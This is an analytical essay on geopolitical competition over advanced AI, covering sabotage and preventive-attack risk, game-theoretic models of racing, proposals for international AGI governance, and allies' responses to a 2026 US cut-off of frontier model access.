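Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Each company that sensibly secures its data centres against hackers would thus remove one of the milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think sabotage could slow AI development but doubt that it could stop it permanently. A defender of the proposal could answer that a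 delay is valuable because it gives governments time to negotiate.

The critics make the stronger argument about stability. But states may sabotage each other's projects even if the threat of sabotage deters nobody, so the proposal is more convincing as a warning that a rival might be tempted to try it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on resilience, so that it could withstand an opponent's advances without winning the race or slowing it down. If resilience worked for both sides, each would have less to fear from falling behind and less reason to strike first.

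### Decisive advantage and nuclear retaliation

A large enough lead might end this manoeuvring. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world completely. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

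Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took a few weeks, a project seven months ahead would probably finish before its nearest competitor began. If it took several years, other projects would be making the same transition at the same time, and probably none would gain a decisive lead.

A decisive advantage in AI would go well beyond the American position after 1991, when both allies and weak adversaries could refuse American demands. A state with such an advantage could by definition get its way. Others would comply whether or not they consented, and their consent would affect only whether the leader had to use coercion.

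James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons prevent any AI lead from going this far. He does not expect AGI to enable either a reliable strike on a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off computer networks and develop other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker can never test its plan under real conditions.

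Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a state has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly China's estimated stockpile in 2025, and tries to launch them all. If an opponent's first strike and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of them, six would still get through. If they stopped 99.9 per cent, and each warhead's fate were independent of the others', there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one got through. A leader would need extraordinary confidence to strike first at that risk.

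Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it could be used to defend almost any claim about AI. Fearon's point about testing is more useful because it applies to the people who would have to order an attack. Even if the plan's designer were very clever, they would be risking their cities on a plan that had never been tested against a real opponent.

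The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state mainly against conquest and other attacks on its survival. A country with a lead in AI could still use it to undercut a nuclear-armed state's industries, spy on its government or influence its politics. The protection is weaker for Japan, Germany and other countries that have no nuclear weapons and rely on American promises to defend them. An AI lead might therefore give the United States much more influence over its allies than over China.

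Fearon's argument also does not rule out a war that begins from a mistaken belief. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A government that thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack while they still worked.

### Formal models and war games

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND use a simple model in which two identical countries simultaneously choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half.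 If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c* for the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, which raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before *c* is subtracted. If this gain exceeds *c*, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. The table gives an example with the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 10. Each cell gives country 1's expected payoff, then country 2's.

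| | Country 2 careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 30, a country that accelerates while the other is careful gets only 50, so it does better by being careful too. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it will also accelerate, because that gets it 30 instead of 10. Whether they both stay careful then depends on whether they trust each other to do so. If *B*, the loser's payoff, were 70 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 7.5, which is less than the original *c* of 10. This is part of the case for sharing the benefits of AI.

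Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Suppose the accelerating country still gains 10 after subtracting *c*, but would gain 1 more from careful development in every round without AGI. If countries must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual care is stable when the chance of AGI is 5 per cent a round, but not when it is 20 per cent. States may therefore find it harder to cooperate when AGI seems close.

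The model leaves out much of the present rivalry. Its countries are identical, although the United States has at least five times China's computing power. They have the same information, and neither can attack the other. Because *B* is always positive, the loser receives some benefit from AGI, so the model does not include the fear of being dominated by the winner.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does allow sabotage. In its basic model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the United States and China choose to sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible once Root adds shared dangers that grow over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Repetition helps cooperation in some versions of Abraham and colleagues'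 model but not in Root's, so the results depend heavily on how the game is set up.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that both sides should prefer mutual restraint, provided each can trust the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, which can't be derived from a model.

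*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could make a state more or less likely to attack a rival's AGI programme. The AI research newsletter *Import AI*, in issue 430, summarises the study as finding that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. According to Patell and Guest, estimates of the danger vary widely, with Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

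In the war game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

A game like this can show that a path to war is plausible and how pressure builds along it, but not how probable war is. Real officials might fear a nuclear war more than the players do, since players lose nothing if their country is bombed. Officials might also doubt the technology for longer, whereas the game's designers decide in advance that radically powerful AI is within reach. The designers also created the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

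### When a gap deters and when it provokes

A lead deters resistance if rivals think they can neither stop it nor match it, and if they can live with the result. It provokes resistance if they expect to lose something vital and still have time to prevent it. A lead that would discourage everyone once complete could therefore provoke an attack before then. The danger of attack should be greatest when a rival sees the gap widening quickly, has lost hope of catching up, distrusts the leader's promises and believes an attack would work without bringing nuclear retaliation.

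China does not currently meet these conditions. Its developers are months behind, and its nuclear weapons protect it from conquest. As long as it can catch up by building or copying, it has little reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing towards superintelligence yet, though *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts it would start "overnight" if the United States got there first.

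Some policies that lengthen the American lead could make the dangerous conditions more likely. Export controls on chips and tighter secrecy make it harder for China to catch up peacefully, and secrecy also makes it harder to judge the size of the lead. These measures might discourage China from competing if they held it back for good before it felt threatened. But if China concluded partway through that it was running out of time, it would find sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan more attractive.

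Most other countries could not stop an American lead even if they feared it. They lack the forces to attack American data centres, and most also lack the computing power to compete, so the material account predicts that they would adapt. But the lead would still depend on the willingness of some governments to keep supplying the United States, even if they had little reason to resist by force. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips.

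## Whether an AI lead could rest on consent

After 1945, America's allies could see its restraint in the troops on their soil, their access to American markets and Washington's willingness to listen to them. A United States that led in AI could keep all these arrangements. But if its strength came mainly from AI, other governments would judge its restraint by how it shared and used that technology, and promises about that are harder to believe.

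### Access that the leader can switch off

Most countries use advanced AI by sending requests to a model that runs on a foreign company's computers. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) point out that countries cannot stockpile such a service. A country that loses its oil supplier can draw on reserves, and one that loses its arms supplier can fly the aircraft it already has until the spare parts run out, but a country cut off from a hosted model loses it at once. The company can close the account, and the US government can force it to do so through export controls or sanctions.

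A promise of access to AI is weak because the leader gives up very little by breaking it. The leader can close a customer's account in minutes and lose little more than that customer's fees, whereas pulling troops out of Germany would take the United States months and mean losing its bases there.

In 2026 few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depend on the most advanced models, so losing access to them would do limited harm. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect the harm to grow as countries build AI into essential services. An ally thus becomes easier to threaten the longer it trusts the leader. They also cite reports that Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over British food-safety standards.

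Some governments want to run foreign models in data centres on their own soil. Winter-Levy and Leicht doubt that this solves the problem of dependence, because a model falls behind without updates from its developer, and the chips need maintenance and replacement parts from supply chains that the United States controls. They are right, but they may undervalue the extra time a country would have to respond if it were cut off. If the developer could not disable the model remotely, a hospital could go on using an ageing version while its government looked for another supplier. National developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada provide another fallback, although their models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

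### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other side destroy its missiles. Inspectors would have much less to look at with AI, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which model is running inside or what it is doing. Companies can also use a model themselves before they sell it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own.

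An ally promised equal access would need to know whether the leader was withholding a stronger model and whether the model the ally received was impartial. Japanese officials, for example, would struggle to notice if a model gave them slightly worse advice whenever Japan was in a trade dispute with the United States.

In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI in 2026, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that tighter American chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if chips could eventually help verify how their owners use them.

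Private ownership complicates these promises further. The US government both makes America's promises to NATO and commands the troops who would keep them, but private companies own the leading AI systems. An ally therefore needs the company to promise to keep serving it, and Washington to promise not to order the company to stop. A new chief executive or president could reconsider their predecessor's promise. Foreign governments also have fewer ways to follow a company's decisions than to follow a debate in Congress, so the openness that Ikenberry valued in American politics gives them less reassurance.

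Competition between companies helps allies a little, because a country that one company turns away can try another, although an export ban would apply to all of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that a company is less likely than a government to turn AGI into rule over the world, because the company's own government has far more force and could take control of it. That is a reason to worry less about the companies, but it should not reassure governments that fear Washington.

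### If domination becomes cheaper

In the earlier numerical example, a dominating leader took 80 and spent 25 on enforcement, so it kept 55, while a leader trusted to restrain itself kept 60. AI could lower the enforcement cost. Anthropic argues in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may end this dependence. The paper is about the Chinese Communist Party, but any state that wanted to dominate others could benefit in the same way. Walt counted checking other governments' promises among the burdens of coercion, and AI systems could do much of that work too.

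Once enforcement costs less than 20, domination nets more than 60 and restraint no longer pays for itself. The promise becomes fragile before that point. If *e* is the cost of enforcement, the leader keeps its promise when:

60 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 75 + (80 − *e*)*w* / (1 − *w*)

This simplifies to *w* ≥ 15 / (*e* − 5), where *w* is again the leader's weight on the future. The required weight is 0.75 when enforcement costs 25, 0.88 when it costs 22, and 1 when it costs 20.

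People who hope for restraint usually hope for leaders who take the long view, but when enforcement costs less than 20, a more patient leader is harder to restrain. If enforcement costs 15, domination nets 65, and a leader who breaks its promise gains 15 immediately and another 5 in every later period. A one-off penalty has to outweigh all these gains combined, so it must be at least 30 if the leader's weight on the future is 0.75, and at least 60 if the weight is 0.9. In the original example, a penalty of 15 was enough for any leader.

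The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much AI would reduce the real cost of enforcement. They also leave out resistance at home, where voters might object to domination however little it cost.

### What the leader still needs from others

AI could also make willing allies more valuable. Suppose partners who trust the leader contribute an extra 10 in each period, in chips, equipment, data and purchases that it could not obtain by force. Restraint then nets 70. If the leader breaks its promise, it still receives the extra 10 until the others react, and nets 85.

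| | Enforcement costs 25 | Enforcement costs 15 | Enforcement costs 15, and willing partners add 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination, each period | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Restraint, each period | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Period of the breach | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| Weight on the future needed for restraint | 0.75 | None below 1 is enough | 0.75 |

The extra 10 restores the original result exactly. Whether AI makes restraint more or less likely therefore depends on which it increases faster, the ease of coercion or the value of help that coercion cannot secure.

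The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is the best example of such help. Winter-Levy and Leicht stress that chip factories need continuing access to its equipment and expertise, so its customers cannot buy once and then ignore it. Data is a weaker source of influence, because an AI company that has bought or copied a country's records may never need that country again. India could keep some of the influence its large stores of professional-services data provide by granting access only within lasting partnerships.

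Allies can also help the United States put AI to work. It has much less manufacturing capacity than China, so it may need South Korean and Japanese factories and German precision engineering. Foreign customers help American companies pay for computing power. Germany and Britain have less to bargain with on energy, since both have high energy costs and face local opposition to large data centres.

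These advantages may not last. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the United States could build its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to develop AGI. AI might also help American engineers design substitutes for what allies now supply. Allies probably have the most bargaining power before an American lead is complete, so they have good reason to seek terms now that would still hold afterwards.

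### Coalitions of democracies

An arrangement that made an AI lead acceptable would have to give partners a voice in decisions and a share of the benefits, and make the leader worse off if it broke its word. It would also have to let partners leave without being ruined, because their agreement means little if they cannot refuse.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that supported the coalition. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same offer. Amodei thought that, optimistically, this could lead to an "eternal 1991" in which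 democracies kept the upper hand.

Amodei acknowledged that this would be very difficult. The first problem is the word "eternal". In Ikenberry's theory, a leader accepts limits partly to protect itself after its advantage shrinks, and a leader that expected to stay on top forever would lose that motive. The essay also does not explain how the members would share decisions, or what they could do if the strongest of them broke its promises.

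Anthropic's 2026 paper describes the lead more precisely than the coalition. In its preferred scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, well above the recent average of seven months. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries that sets the rules for AI, and this extends the lead. In the other scenario, Chinese developers stay close behind and China wins customers with cheaper systems.

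Anthropic would gain commercially from much of what it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its models, and support for American AI exports would bring it customers. That does not make its argument wrong. The argument is close to Wohlforth's view that goodwill follows strength, and the paper offers allies no vote, no binding rule on access and no terms for leaving. It recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad to keep Chinese suppliers out, which would also make the host countries more dependent on the United States.

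Ding doubts that the world has to choose between these two scenarios. He writes in ChinAI that American and Chinese AI are already mixed together, as when the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He also argues that armies and economies take decades to absorb technologies as general as electricity, so a lead of a year or two may matter less than Anthropic expects. He allows that AI could be an exception if it speeds up its own development.

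### A project modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat is a precedent for giving allies a real vote. It was an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted to win goodwill in the Cold War. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On important decisions it also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, though in practice most decisions were unanimous.

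The members agreed to renegotiate later, and from 1973 new terms capped the American share at 40 per cent. Washington had agreed to renegotiate in return for early control, when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse such a trade over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and all members would stop training the most advanced models elsewhere.

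The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Ten per cent would go to countries that kept to the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which principles it should follow, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

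The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. The only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree.

The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, if engineers could make this work, and unlocking it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. These measures would bind the leading country more tightly than any vote. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and a government that controlled the data centre might copy it then. In its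 2025 report, Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

Leaving would also be harder than it was for Intelsat's members, who eventually built their own satellite systems, because a country that had given up training advanced models would have few alternatives.

### Ownership and shared benefits

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to build on existing property rights. People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, and the host government would promise not to nationalise them. Wealthy and powerful investors would then have their own reasons to oppose a seizure. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could confiscate them as a last resort if the United States broke the agreement.

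Bostrom defends the plan as fairer than a purely American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while for a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else it would be about 0.96. His plan is more equal by this measure, but both figures describe extreme inequality.

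Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control either. Bostrom suggests different classes of shares, some with one vote each and others with as many as 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 per cent would carry 91 per cent of the votes. He offers these classes only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread.

The greater weakness is that Washington could restrict exports of AI without taking anyone's shares. Bostrom accepts that a host government might do this on security grounds. A Japanese pension fund could keep collecting its dividends while Japan lost access to the models.

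A leader could instead share benefits without sharing control. Forethought proposes a modest version of this, reserving 10 per cent of shares for law-abiding countries, with half divided equally between them and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the shares. Countries that accepted the rules would also get cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

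A shared benefit reassures its recipients more if the leader cannot take it back. The leader can stop a dividend or close an account, but it cannot easily recover chips that are already in another country, and it cannot recall an open-weight model after its release. The benefits that are hardest to take back are also the most dangerous to share. Amodei compared his plan to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

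| Design | Partners' voice | What binds the leader | Shared benefit | Cost to a partner of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Not specified | Its need for allies' chips, equipment and markets | Access to AI in return for support | High if it relies on hosted models |
| Intelsat-style project | Can block major decisions | Shutdown switches, split models and data centres abroad | Profits for members, a smaller share for others | High, since it has stopped training its own advanced models |
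| Open ownership | Votes attached to shares | Property law and assets abroad | Dividends and tax revenue | Low for an investor, high for a country that relies on the models |
| Benefit-sharing alone | None | Little, unless the benefit is irrevocable | The main purpose | Loss of the benefit |

Washington may be least willing to accept the Intelsat design because it binds the leader most firmly. Forethought thinks allies could press for this design by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, but admits that such threats are far from current politics.

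### Legitimate to whom

An arrangement that satisfied every member could still look like domination to outsiders. The physicist Max Tegmark, who considers Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed, reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". A critic in *Current Affairs* objected that Amodei would strengthen the American military just after it had invaded another country. And 1991 is a poor model for winning over rivals, because the Soviet Union collapsed that year and Russia later used force against the settlement that followed.

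Forethought admits that its choice of nine founding countries, which have about 9 per cent of the world's people, is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world. Its main defence is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up too much power, and that the likely alternative is an American project in which nobody else has any say. This is a good reason for outsiders to prefer the coalition, but their governments could still resent it.

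*AGI and World Government* offers another defence, based on the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. These arguments concern avoiding dictatorship and including a range of moral views, and they give a Nigerian or an Indonesian no reason to accept that nine other countries have the right to decide for them.

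The coalition could stay open to rival countries. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Bostrom would let rival governments buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, but expects they might still run their own AI projects for fear of depending on the United States. Anthropic argues that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead were large, while Ding doubts that a large lead would necessarily be safer. Both could be partly right, since a government can negotiate under pressure while still looking for ways to avoid the arrangement.

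China can tolerate an American-led coalition without regarding it as legitimate, but only if it believes the coalition will not threaten it. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty, though in its design only the founders can shut the project down. Giving China that power too would make the assurances more believable, but Washington would almost certainly refuse. China at least has nuclear weapons to protect it if the coalition breaks its promise, while Brazil and Indonesia would have to rely on the promise alone.

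## How states have responded to the American AI lead so far

Other governments have been responding to the American lead in AI for several years. What they have paid for or given up is better evidence of their response than what they have said. Most of their behaviour falls into four classes, though one government can be in two or three at once.

| Response | Test |
|---|---|
| Joining | The government accepts a cost or restriction at American request, or builds its AI on American technology without paying for an alternative |
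| Hedging | It keeps using American AI but spends money or passes laws to depend on it less |
| Soft balancing | It uses diplomacy, institutions or economic measures to frustrate American AI policy, and gives something up to do so |
| Hard balancing | It builds weapons or a military alliance to offset the military power that AI gives the United States |

A critical speech or a vote that requires no sacrifice passes none of these tests. Hedging is the hardest class to identify, because every rich country would like its own AI industry no matter who leads. Brooks and Wohlforth's way of telling balancing from bargaining can help. A programme is a hedge if the government would drop it once it had guaranteed access to American AI. If the government would continue anyway, the programme is ordinary industrial policy or an attempt to close the gap with the United States.

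### Allies and the chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment controls would have been much less effective without Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could have sold China much of what American companies no longer could. In 2023 Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export-control list, and the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of ASML's machines. Both governments put sales to a large customer at risk, so they meet the test for joining more clearly than any other state.

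It is harder to say whether they joined willingly. The Dutch trade minister insisted that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one, and months of negotiation followed before it acted. Washington claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology, and could have used it against ASML. When it extended its control over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. In Hurd's terms, this looks like a mixture of coercion and self-interest, perhaps with some real agreement that China's army should not have the chips.

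South Korea relies on American troops far more than the Netherlands does, but it adopted no matching equipment controls in 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix, which own large memory-chip factories in China, sought American permission to keep supplying them. If the need for protection decided which states joined the controls, South Korea should have been among the first, though the comparison is imperfect because it makes less of the equipment that Washington most wanted to control.

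### Pax Silica

The American-led grouping Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, asks much less of its members. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Canada, the European Union and Taiwan attended the launch only as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU as a member by June, along with Germany, the Netherlands, India and the United Arab Emirates.

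The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, encourages cooperation on everything from minerals to the most advanced models. Its signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. It has no provision for votes, a budget, deadlines or penalties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy. The declaration makes nothing harder for the United States to do, so it is not a binding institution by Ikenberry's standard. Signing also commits a state to little, so a signature is weak evidence of consent.

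Members of Pax Silica mostly hope for investment and easier purchases of American AI. The Philippine government has proposed a technology corridor with sites for chip design, data centres, critical minerals and possibly a chip factory, according to The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). The current terms make members more like favoured customers than co-owners. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that signatories will get help buying American AI, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the American programme that promotes AI exports.

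Some important suppliers have not signed the Pax Silica declaration. Taiwan takes part anyway, and Indonesia, which has large deposits of nickel and silica sand, appears to have separate arrangements with American organisations, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Taiwan's disputed status probably explains why it has not signed more than any reluctance does, because its representatives endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the American side.

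On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a longer text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Five groups have been proposed. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, an Israeli official presented the agreement as a way to gain technological sovereignty through "deep alliances".

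The declaration defines what members should protect more fully than its predecessor did, but it still doesn't say what the United States owes partners that provide this protection. It also calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion. This presumably meant coercion by China, though several signatories could have applied the phrase to American tariffs.

Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, but a new American export rule treats it the same as Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud provider can equip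 a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Washington had already shown that it could abruptly withdraw access to AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for everyone.

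Before the order, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical systems such as energy, water and health care. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among them. The official reason for the order was national security, and nobody suggested that the allies had done anything to deserve it. Amazon had reportedly warned the White House beforehand that users could get around some of the models' safeguards.

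Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects similar reactions from very different European politicians. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe could not remain an open market that depended on technology controlled elsewhere. The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government turned it off. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should speed up work on its own models.

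The cut-off dominated discussion of AI at the G7 summit in France a few days later, where leaders mostly asked for more American AI. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the new technologies should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that access was in both sides' interest. Delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status that would let approved countries or companies use the restricted models, but the summit ended without an agreement.

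President Emmanuel Macron of France gave Washington a more self-interested reason to restore access. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports his argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it might be shut off at any moment. In the earlier numerical example, lost customers are part of the penalty that makes a leader keep its promise. But that penalty is small when customers have no better alternative, as was the case in June 2026.

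The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, and foreign governments gained no assurance that they could invoke in a future case. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so the problem extended beyond Anthropic's dispute with the White House.

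The governments complained and lobbied, but they did not retaliate or give anything up, so none of this was soft balancing. The National reported that 35 countries signed an American-sponsored declaration on AI opportunity on 25 June, while the order was still in force. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, and ten more countries joined Pax Silica the same week.

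### Paying for an alternative

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that, after the order, European researchers agreed that Europe was too dependent but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models, which would make a cut-off less harmful. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. These measures would give Washington more to lose by cutting Europe off.

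Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. His objection makes Röttger's plan look better in the short run. But a trade threat is credible only if Europe can bear the consequences, and its weak response to the tariffs of 2025 suggests it might not be able to.

The main national programmes began well before the cut-off.

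| Programme | Money or scale | What still comes from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, InvestAI (February 2025) | Aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Europe's leading public supercomputers already run on American chips |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | About $1.25 billion over five years | Most of the chips, chiefly from Nvidia |
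| Canada, compute programme (2024) | C$2 billion over five years, with about C$0.9 billion added in the 2025 budget | Chips, and a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave for the Canadian developer Cohere |
| United Arab Emirates, Stargate UAE (May 2025) | A one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus | Nvidia chips under American licences, with OpenAI and Oracle as partners |
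| Saudi Arabia, Humain (May 2025) | Plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | Nvidia chips under American licences |

If five gigafactories hold 100,000 chips each, the European figure of €20 billion comes to about €40,000 per chip. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that its newest chips would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. If the gigafactories use American chips, most of the money will go to the United States. Europe would control who uses the computers and would keep them if relations worsened, but it would still need American permission to replace them.

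The European, Indian and Canadian programmes barely meet the test for hedging, because all three governments also want jobs and research and would probably spend some of the money even if Washington guaranteed permanent access to American AI. Europe's effort to build its own cloud and chip industries is a clearer hedge, because it is an expensive way to get what American companies already sell.

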